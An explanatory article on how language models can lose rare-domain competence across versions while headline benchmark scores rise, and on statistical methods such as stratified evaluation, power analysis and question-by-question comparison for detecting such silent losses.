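# How AI models can lose rare knowledge while their benchmark scores rise, and how to detect it

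## What rare-domain competence is and how a new model version can lose it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers release these models in successive versions and usually present a new version by its scores on well-known tests. The scores can rise while the model gets worse at a subject few people ask about, such as a disease with a hundred patients, a language with little written text or the politics of a minor medieval state. If the tests contain few or no questions on that subject, nobody notices the decline. A *silent loss* is a fall in competence that the tests used to approve a model do not detect.

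A doctor might enter a patient's findings, such as seizures and short stature, and ask an AI model for the most likely diseases. The model can answer well only if its training linked those findings to the right disease. For a rare disease, the training data may have contained very little text connecting the two.

### How developers build a model

A model's parameters store what it learns from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numbers that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A model's knowledge of the link between a disease and its symptoms depends on a great many parameters at once. Those parameters also support other facts and skills, so training on one subject can disturb the model's answers on another.

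Training runs in three stages, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of six open models, gives figures for each. The first, *pretraining*, supplies most of the knowledge. The developers start with an untrained model and train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model, which has about 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. *Mid-training* continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, here about 1.9 trillion tokens weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following.

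*Post-training* then trains the model for particular kinds of work. The K2 team trained five copies by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each copy specialised in one area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions (which included declining questions when appropriate). The team merged the five into a single model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked demonstrations.

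Each training stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A page on an obscure metabolic disorder might appear a few times in pretraining and never again, while training on about two trillion later tokens keeps changing the same parameters. The K2 team ran evaluations throughout to catch regressions, but evaluations can only reveal regressions in what they test. The team also chose its pretraining mix by predicting the benchmark scores for each option. In this case the method favored more web text, which probably helps with rare subjects, but it doesn't guarantee a mix that does.

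A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a *headline benchmark* is a widely reported one whose result is a single average score. Typical examples are MMLU, a set of undergraduate exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading models above 90% on MMLU and above 80% on GPQA. These scores are good evidence that a model is competent in the subjects university exams cover, but weak evidence of what it knows about a disorder that no exam mentions.

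### Why most subjects are rare

People write a great deal about a few subjects and very little about most. How often each subject comes up roughly follows Zipf's law, in which the item at rank *r* appears about 1/*r* times as often as the item at rank 1. If 10,000 diseases followed this rule exactly and the most discussed had a million mentions, the tenth would have 100,000, the thousandth 1,000, and the last 100. The top hundred diseases would account for 53% of all mentions, and the bottom five thousand for 7%. The common end of such a ranking is called its *head* and the rare end its *tail*.

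Real counts look much the same. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open model family. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Luxembourg is a sovereign state with plenty of press coverage, so a disease with a hundred patients would be mentioned far less often.

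Language models tend to be less accurate on facts that appear in fewer of their pretraining documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each of a set of factual questions, the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

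The human results suggest that obscure questions are not simply harder, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, while both models did badly on those that had lost few. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, which made the second model slightly weaker overall and may explain a little of the fall, but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

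They also found that accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Extending the trend line, they estimated that a BLOOM-style model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than a hundred relevant documents. That forecast is dated, because the largest models then trained on hundreds of billions of tokens rather than fifteen trillion. It also covered only short factual questions. Later work also found a link between frequency and accuracy. Chan and colleagues trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, and early in training the models tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often. The bias shrank with further training, but even late in training, accuracy was higher when the correct answer was the more frequent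 name.

Current models are also less accurate at diagnosing rarer diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 real patient records, grouped by how common each disease is. Eight small open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, put the right disease first in around 40% of the less rare cases. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, none exceeded 4.6%. Averaging by disease instead of by patient narrows the difference to between twofold and sixfold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, reached 18.6% on the ultra-rare cases, and 22.4% with step-by-step reasoning switched on. A simple program that matches findings against curated disease profiles got 25.6%, so a substantial share of these cases could be solved from the findings alone.

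### What counts as a rare domain

A *rare domain* is a subject, language or kind of case that makes up a very small share of training text and of test questions. This definition rests on frequency alone. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no agreed definition of rare knowledge and calls frequency necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal rarity, and objects that raw counts miss importance, since a fact that hardly appears on the web may be basic to contract law or materials science. That is a fair objection to using counts to decide what matters, and a reason to measure importance separately rather than include it in the definition of "rare".

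The share of rare diseases a model fails on can be very different from the share of patients it fails on. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (2019), Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues analysed Orphanet, a European database that lists 6,172 rare diseases. They estimate that rare diseases together affect 263 to 446 million people at any one time. But of the 3,585 diseases with usable figures, 390 account for more than 98% of the patients. Jiang and colleagues class the other 3,195 as ultra-rare. A model that failed on all of those would fail on 89% of the diseases but fewer than 2% of the patients. Neither percentage measures how much a missed diagnosis harms a patient.

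A disease that few people have can still appear often in text. Progeria, a disorder of premature ageing, has only a few hundred known patients, yet journalists and film-makers have covered it for decades. Jiang and colleagues sorted their cases by prevalence, and when they compared diseases with similar amounts of text, the accuracy gap between rare and common diseases hardly changed. They had too few matched pairs to conclude that exposure in training plays no part. So prevalence is a usable but imperfect stand-in for text frequency.

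Competence in a rare domain includes skill as well as facts. A model might list the features of a disease correctly when someone names it, but never suggest the disease when a doctor describes a patient who has it. Badhe and colleagues count diagnostic workflows and legal procedures as rare knowledge because practitioners follow them daily but seldom write them down. A new version can therefore keep the facts but lose the ability to use them, and a test of factual recall would not detect the loss.

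### Getting worse, gaining less, and never having been good

People who complain that a new model is bad at their subject may be describing different problems. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version on 100 common and 100 ultra-rare cases. The figures below are invented.

| What happened to the rare domain | Common cases correct, old to new | Ultra-rare cases correct, old to new |
|---|---|---|
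| It got worse | 60 to 75 | 30 to 22 |
| It improved less than the rest | 60 to 75 | 30 to 33 |
| The model never mastered it | 60 to 75 | 4 to 4 |

Only the top row shows a loss, and even there the average over all 200 cases rises, from 45% to 48.5%. The gap between common and ultra-rare cases widens in every row, so a widening gap doesn't prove that anything has declined, though both critics and developers can confuse the two.

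The bottom row is also easy to misread, because a model cannot lose knowledge it never had. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by reporting a ceiling, the largest loss possible given how much the model truly got right beforehand. A small model that diagnoses 4.6% of ultra-rare cases can lose at most 4.6 points. If its successor scores about the same, that is very little evidence that the new training preserves rare knowledge.

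### When "forgetting" is the right word

Harmon and colleagues count a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a stage of post-training and incorrectly after. They always compare the model with the checkpoint (the saved set of parameters) from which that training began. The word "forgotten" fits because further training changed parameters that had produced the right answer, and the model stopped giving it. They note that the parameters may still hold the fact, since a model can fail to produce what it has stored.

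Many updates fit this description. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often keep a released model current by continued fine-tuning, which avoids the cost of pretraining again. Other new versions share little more than a name with their predecessor. K2-Horizon succeeded an earlier model, K2-V2, but its pretraining began from fresh parameters. If K2-V2 could recognise some rare disorder and K2-Horizon cannot, K2-Horizon never learned it, perhaps because the new pretraining text mentioned it less. The result is the same for the doctor, so "loss" is a reasonable name for it. But the developer needs to know whether a model forgot the disorder or never learned it, to decide whether to examine the training stages or the pretraining data. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, because most developers publish little about how they built a given version.

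### Where losses come from

Badhe and colleagues sort the causes of weak rare knowledge into four levels. The first is pretraining. A fact's expected contribution to the parameter updates is proportional to how often it appears, so the last disease in the illustration above contributes one ten-thousandth as much as the first, and updates from common material can overwrite that contribution. The second level is how the model represents text. The software that cuts text into tokens breaks unusual names into fragments, and common features overlap with rare ones and interfere with them. The third level is post-training. Training on human preferences tends to use small collections of mostly familiar topics, and it can teach a model to hedge or give generic answers about anything obscure. The fourth level is generating the answer. Standard methods discard the least probable words before choosing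 one, and the correct rare term may be among those discarded.

This scheme explains why rare knowledge is fragile in any model. It is less of a guide to change between versions, since most of these pressures acted on the old version too, and it leaves out compression altogether. The routes by which a new version ends up worse are more specific:

- A fresh pretraining run may use a mix of text in which the domain has a smaller share.
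- Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on other material can shift the parameters on which a rare fact depends, or make the model less likely to produce it.
- Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, and whatever those outputs leave out the student has to get from elsewhere or do without.
- Pruning deletes some of a model's parameters and quantization stores them less precisely, and either can damage knowledge that had little support to begin with.
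- Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can under-represent rare material, and the shortfall can grow when each model learns from the output of the one before.

These are ordinary practices. The K2-Horizon release alone involved reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for the flagship, distillation for the smallest model, roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, and 23 quantized builds for people with less hardware.

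## How averages hide a failing domain, and how to test each domain separately

The average score on a headline benchmark is a weighted sum of a model's accuracies in the separate domains:

*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Each *a* is the accuracy in one domain, and each *w* is the fraction of the questions that come from that domain. If you run two versions of a model on the same test, the weights *w* stay fixed, so the change in the score is the sum of the changes in each domain's accuracy, weighted by *w*.

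Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 50 of them on rare diseases. The old version of a model gets 35 of the 50 right (70%) and the new version gets 20 (40%). On the other 9,950 questions, the new version scores 2 points higher. The overall score rises by 0.005 × (−30) + 0.995 × 2 = 1.84 points. If the new version had got all 50 wrong, the overall score would still have risen by 1.64 points.

If a domain with weight *w* falls by *f* points, the average still rises whenever the rest of the test gains more than *wf*/(1 − *w*) points. Here that is 0.15 points. An effect that small can't be detected in the headline score, because even with 10,000 questions, the difference between two separately tested models has a margin of error of about 1.3 points at 70% accuracy.

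Some benchmarks average over subjects instead of questions. This gives small subjects more weight, but a large fall in one subject can still go unnoticed. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a 30-point fall in one would lower an equally weighted average by about half a point.

An average can hide weak performance even in a large domain. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) account for 22.45% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, about sixty times as many as in a domain with 50 questions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models and found that choosing the top 50 by overall score left out about 22% of the models best suited to STEM work.

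### Offsets, retired questions and single-ability scores

Even a large domain can fail unnoticed if the others improve. With ten equally weighted domains, the average stays the same if one domain falls 18 points and the other nine each gain 2.

Benchmarks also go out of use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Developers then switch to reporting a harder test, and results on any rare-domain questions in the old one are no longer reported. Harder tests often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, so they can't detect when a new version loses the ability to answer questions that current models get right.

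Some newer methods choose questions automatically, with a similar effect. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks the questions that give the most information about each model's ability. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about five times higher at *p* = 0.5 than at *p* = 0.95. The method therefore tends to skip questions that a strong model will probably get right. This works well for following a model through pretraining, and on MMLU it gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling with a fiftieth of the questions. But evaluators need some of the skipped questions to detect silent losses.

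The same method scores each model with a single ability number, a technique from educational testing called item response theory. The probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. (This *a* is not the accuracy in the earlier formula.) Because *a* is always positive, a higher *θ* raises the predicted chance of success on every question. Suppose a new version's ability rises by 0.2, and consider a rare-disease question with *a* = 1 that the old version had a 70% chance of answering. The formula predicts 74% for the new version. If the true figure is 40%, the difference ends up in the model's error term, which leaderboards rarely publish.

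The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same kind of formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on one and from 25% to 72% on the other. No change in the index can raise one expected score and lower the other. This simplification is reasonable for comparing models across many years, but it makes the index a poor test for regressions.

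People still score models with a single number because it fits most of the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in their scores. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability. But their models range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and almost any two abilities will rise together across so wide a range. Even with a correlation of 0.965, STEM ability varies by about a quarter of a standard deviation among models with the same non-STEM ability, so two successive versions can easily differ in STEM ability even if their non-STEM ability is the same.

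Models with similar accuracy can also succeed on different questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They report two models whose totals differ by only 14.

One remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each domain, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) does, so that one estimate can fall while another rises. Someone must still define the domains and write enough questions for each. Difficulty ratings from one language also may not hold in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, averaged over six languages, 31.8% of MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For Swahili the figure was 69%. An evaluator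 who wants to track ability in Swahili should therefore estimate the difficulties from answers in Swahili.

### How uneven are models within a benchmark?

Two studies measure how much an average hides. In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi tested 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They propose a measure called HARMONY, which is high when a model performs about equally well across the parts of a benchmark.

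Their method first sorts a benchmark's questions into between 2 and 20 groups, putting questions together if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible next tokens on them. It then scores how close each group's accuracy *a* is to the overall accuracy *A*, using the formula exp(−((*a* − *A*)/*b*)²), where *b* is a typical spread between groups and is never less than 2 points. The method multiplies each group's score by its share of the questions and rescales the results to add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these rescaled values (a standard measure of how evenly they are spread) divided by its maximum possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

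To test whether low values matter, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed overly similar questions from benchmarks, cutting up to half the questions where HARMONY was low. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially and often significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They also followed two OLMo 2 models through pretraining and found that performance became more even across groups while average accuracy changed only slightly.

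HARMONY is much less useful for detecting a rare-domain loss because it weights groups by size. For example, the 9,950 common questions in the 10,000-question test could be divided into four equal groups, with the 50 rare questions as a fifth. If all five groups start at 70%, HARMONY is 0.877. If the others then rise to 72%, HARMONY is 0.861 whether the rare group falls to 40% or to zero. It measures how well the average represents most of the questions, and a domain of 50 has little effect on that. The groups also depend on the model, so a comparison of two versions should use the same fixed grouping for both, which the formula allows.

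*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks containing 839,000 questions in ten languages. Its developers trained a small language model to label each question with one or more of 64 subjects, grouped into six broad categories. On questions with known labels, the model got the subject right 87.1% of the time.

The team then tested 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions. In about 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%), one model scored higher on Science and the other scored higher on Art & Sports. Among pairs whose overall scores differed by at most 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. The median *profile gap*, which is the average absolute difference across subject categories, was 4.70 points. Chance inflates the profile gap, since even two equally good models will differ a little in every category, and labelling errors blur the categories.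 Neither seems likely to account for a profile gap nearly four times the overall gap.

The mix of questions also affected scores. The team drew a thousand questions at a time using four methods, two of which imitated the subject mix of existing benchmarks. A model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points on average depending on the method, more than many of the gains developers announce. Both studies compare different models, so neither shows how often a new version of the same model gets worse in one domain.

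### Setting up a test for each domain

*Stratified evaluation* divides a test into strata, such as languages, groups of diseases or periods of history, and scores each one separately. The evaluator should write down the strata before seeing any results. Someone who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a group whose score appears to have fallen, or draw the boundaries so that no group's score does. Specialists can choose strata better than the developer, who may not know which distinctions matter, such as the difference between knowing a disease's features and diagnosing it.

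Each stratum needs its own sample. A random thousand questions from the 10,000-question test would include about five on rare diseases. The evaluator should set a minimum number of questions for every stratum, even if that means writing new ones. Both versions of the model should get the same questions with the same instructions. Anyone who wants an overall score can combine the stratum scores using weights that suit the intended use.

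The results should list every stratum with its old accuracy, new accuracy, change and margin of error, and name the worst change. Publishing only the average of the strata could again hide a failing domain. "No significant fall" may only mean that the stratum had too few questions to detect one. An evaluator can claim that a domain's accuracy has not fallen by more than 5 points only if the change minus its margin of error is above −5 points.

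### How many questions a stratum needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics for comparing two language models. They start with the standard error, which is how much a measured accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy because of the particular questions on the test. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy on 50 questions, that is 6.5 percentage points.

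If two models take separate sets of 50 questions, their standard errors combine to √(6.5² + 6.5²) = 9.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 9.2, or about 18 points, so a fall of 10 points could appear even if nothing had changed. The 30-point fall in the example stands out only because it is so large.

An evaluator planning a test needs to know how likely it is to detect a fall of a given size. This probability is the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target. Miller's formula for the number of questions reduces to

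*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the fall to detect, *V* is the variance of the difference in score on a question, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. With separate question sets at 70% accuracy, *V* is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. Detecting a 5-point fall then takes 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 questions for each model.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the variance. Suppose the new version loses the correct answer on 10% of the questions and gains it on 5%. The net fall is again 5 points, but *V* is now only about 0.15, so about 470 shared questions are enough. Developers can always do this with their own models, so they have little excuse for comparing two versions on different questions.

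These figures assume that each question is an independent sample of the domain, but questions often come in groups. When Miller allowed for this grouping in DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, which has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the questions. A rare-disease test with ten questions on each of five diseases could have the same problem, because a new version that has lost its knowledge of one disease may fail all ten questions about it.

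A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, which adds further error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this error is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This is easier than writing new questions in a field where few people can write them, but it doesn't widen the range of facts the test covers.

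### Many strata produce false alarms

Testing many domains makes it likely that some will appear to fall by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests 57 independent subjects at the usual 5% significance level, and accuracy has not changed in any of them. On average, nearly three subjects will still show a significant change, and about half of those changes will be falls. The probability of at least one false result is about 95%. If each model answers a different set of 50 questions in each subject, the largest apparent fall among the 57 unchanged subjects would typically be about 21 percentage points.

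The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% divided by 57, the second with 5% divided by 56, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the strata it flags, so it detects more real falls but also allows some false alarms.

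Such corrections can change conclusions even on large tests. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, to re-examine the published MMLU scores of nine models. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and comparing the models question by question might have confirmed more of the gaps.

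Correcting for many comparisons raises the number of questions needed. The last column of the table makes this correction by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 57. The table assumes a starting accuracy of 70% and statistical power of 80%. For shared questions, it also assumes that 15% of answers change.

| Fall to detect | Separate questions for each model, one stratum | Shared questions, one stratum | Shared questions in each of 57 strata, corrected |
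|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 120 | 260 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 470 | 1,040 |
| 2 points | 8,240 | 2,940 | 6,520 |

Detecting a 5-point fall in any of 57 subjects therefore takes about 59,000 questions, four times as many as MMLU contains. The correction also weakens small tests. If each model answers a different set of 50 questions, the chance of detecting the fall from 70% to 40% is about 88% without the correction and 43% with it.

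For a developer deciding whether to release a model, missing a real loss may do more harm than investigating a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to screen all the strata with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, then retest the flagged ones on new questions. Retesting only those strata takes far fewer questions than giving every stratum a large sample, and using new questions removes the bias of picking the worst results.

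### When to pool small strata

Combining small strata gives more precise estimates but can hide a loss. Suppose there are five strata of 50 questions, again with separate questions for each model. If one stratum falls by 30 points and the other four gain 2 each, the combined score falls by 4.4 points, which is within its margin of about 8. The evaluator would miss the loss, even though the 30-point fall exceeds that stratum's own margin of 18.

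Now suppose scores in all five languages fall by 10 points. No single language's fall exceeds its margin, but the combined fall exceeds the pooled margin. Pooling therefore helps when the strata are likely to fall together, for instance because a new pretraining mix contains less text in all five languages, but it does harm when only one of them fails.

BenchHub merged categories with fewer than 80 questions into a miscellaneous group within the same broad subject. That is reasonable for ranking models but not for detecting losses in rare domains, where the smallest categories are the ones of interest. It is safer to choose the groups in advance, combine strata that share a likely cause of loss, and publish each stratum's results alongside the combined ones.

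Statisticians often use a hierarchical model as a compromise. It moves each small stratum's estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the estimate is less certain. But this also makes a collapse in a single stratum look smaller. If true changes usually vary by about 5 points and the standard error is 9.2, an observed fall of 30 points is shrunk to about 7.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

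An evaluator can only split results by categories that someone has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised groups of cases on which a model may perform differently.

Their best-known example is pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. They scored the model by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 when the image showed a chest drain, and 0.77 when it didn't. Chest drains treat pneumothorax, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, which kept the overall score high.

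Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In the first, experts list and label the subgroups in advance. This showed that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90% of subtle ones. In the second, experts look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. In the third, a clustering program groups similar cases automatically. On the chest X-rays, clustering produced a high-error group in which 17% of images had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. It found no useful division in a set of bone and joint X-rays. The team considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so the method could not have isolated a very rare condition.

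*Beyond Metadata* (2026), another paper on medical imaging, notes that the failures that matter clinically don't always match the labels developers already have. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the labelling work by having a program choose which examples a person should label next.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its own categories. It first uses a language model to describe the skill each question requires. A second program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm repeatedly divides the skills into smaller groups. The language model then names each group. The result is a tree running from broad skills to narrow ones.

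Starting with the broadest group, EvalTree tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a weak group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak. Otherwise it searches further down, so that a failure in abstract algebra isn't reported as a failure in all of algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

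To find losses between versions, an evaluator could build one tree and test the change in each group. EvalTree would need adjusting for this, because it ignores groups below a minimum size and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for multiple comparisons, although a tree can involve hundreds of tests. A model may also score poorly in a group because the benchmark is faulty. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low in a group that contained many toxic requests, where voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

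*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses the false alarms with a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates of questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the labels at random to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce. A pattern that passes this check must appear again in questions not yet used, in the same direction and with a gap of at least 10 points.

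On 160 questions written to contain a known weakness, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them linked to that weakness. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none. This null result is only weak evidence of even performance, because in simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS detected a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time. A standard Benjamini–Hochberg test, followed by the same retest on unused questions, found the same six patterns and raised fewer false alarms, so the retest appears to matter more than JANUS's shuffled labels.

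### Losses that domain scores cannot detect

Both stratification and automatic discovery need questions in every subject, but full coverage isn't feasible in some fields. Having 470 questions for each of the 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet would require about 2.9 million questions, and many of those diseases may not have 470 distinct facts to ask about. In practice, evaluators have to group diseases into strata. If a stratum has one question for each of 470 diseases, completely forgetting one disease lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points.

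Faulty questions distort scores more in small strata. Paquin and Jain cite a 6.49% error rate in MMLU's answer key. At that rate, the key for a stratum of 50 questions would have about three wrong answers, and a model version that learned the correct facts would lose marks on those questions. Public questions can also leak into training data, which can keep a model's test score steady while its knowledge of the rest of the domain declines. Keeping some questions unpublished helps prevent this.

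A domain score is also an average. If a model scores 70% in a stratum and a new version loses 8% of the answers there but gains a different 8%, its accuracy stays at 70%, even if the lost answers are the ones a doctor most needs.

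## Comparing two model versions question by question

Harmon and colleagues compare the two versions' answers question by question because remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They use US presidents as their example, but the same is true of diseases, since knowing the symptoms of one doesn't help a patient who has another.

Each question then falls into one of four groups. The table gives the shares for the earlier example of a stratum that stays at 70% while losing and gaining 8% of its answers.

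| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | Kept answer: 62% | *Lost answer*: 8% |
| Old version wrong | *Gained answer*: 8% | Wrong both times: 22% |

The old version's accuracy is the share of kept answers plus the share of lost ones, and the new version's is the share of kept answers plus the share of gained ones. The change in accuracy is therefore the share gained minus the share lost, so the same change can come from small or large gains and losses. If accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, the new version may have lost correct answers on anywhere from none to 28% of the questions.

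The average is still the right measure for some purposes. If a company uses a model for a million varied questions, and every mistake does about the same harm, it is no worse off when the new version gains as many correct answers as it loses. But users need to know which answers changed if some mistakes do more harm than others, or if they rely on the model for one subject.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 256 medical exam questions. They then tested it on 512 questions from each of four benchmarks not used in the training. On average, the model's answers went from right to wrong on 3.56% of questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its accuracy rose by 0.05 points. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with a version specialised in coding, and found little forgetting when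 they used averages but a moderate amount when they counted lost answers.

### Negative flips

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term *negative flip* for a lost answer, such as when new software mislabels a photo that the old software labelled correctly. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. Both scored 78.3%, but on 10.4% of the images one network was right and the other was wrong. If these cases split evenly, replacing one network with the other would lose correct answers on about 5.2% of the images.

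Retraining a model from scratch can lose answers even if the developer changes nothing else. A developer who suspects that a new data mix caused a loss should therefore first retrain on the old mix and count how many answers change. This is affordable for small models, but hardly for the largest.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language model updates. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but Llama 2 got 10.27% of all the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right. The rise in accuracy therefore means that Llama 2 corrected Llama 1's answers on 10.44% of the questions. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, Llama 2 would have got about 20% of the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right.

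Some of these losses were avoidable. Echterhoff and colleagues trained Llama 2 further to bring its predictions closer to the old model's wherever its own were wrong. Lost answers fell to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Every lost answer is also a wrong answer, so the higher accuracy may account for part of the fall.

Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide the number of lost answers by the total number of questions, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number the old version answered correctly. For example, the answers Llama 2 lost amount to 10.3% of all the questions, but 14.1% of those Llama 1 answered correctly.

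### Subtracting lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some lost answers were never knowledge. The old version guessed correctly and the new version guessed wrongly. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the *k* options. On average there are then *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy *a* is right by luck on this share of the questions:

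*x* = (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1)

If a model scores 80% on four-option questions, *x*, the share it gets right by guessing, is 6.7%. It answers 73.3% of the questions correctly without guessing, so it can forget the answers to at most that share.

The *chance adjustment* multiplies the old version's share of lucky answers by the new version's share of wrong ones:

chance losses = (1 − *a*ₒₗ𝒹) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*ₙₑ𝓌)

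The adjusted share of lost answers is the observed share minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative. The formula for gained answers subtracts the same amount.

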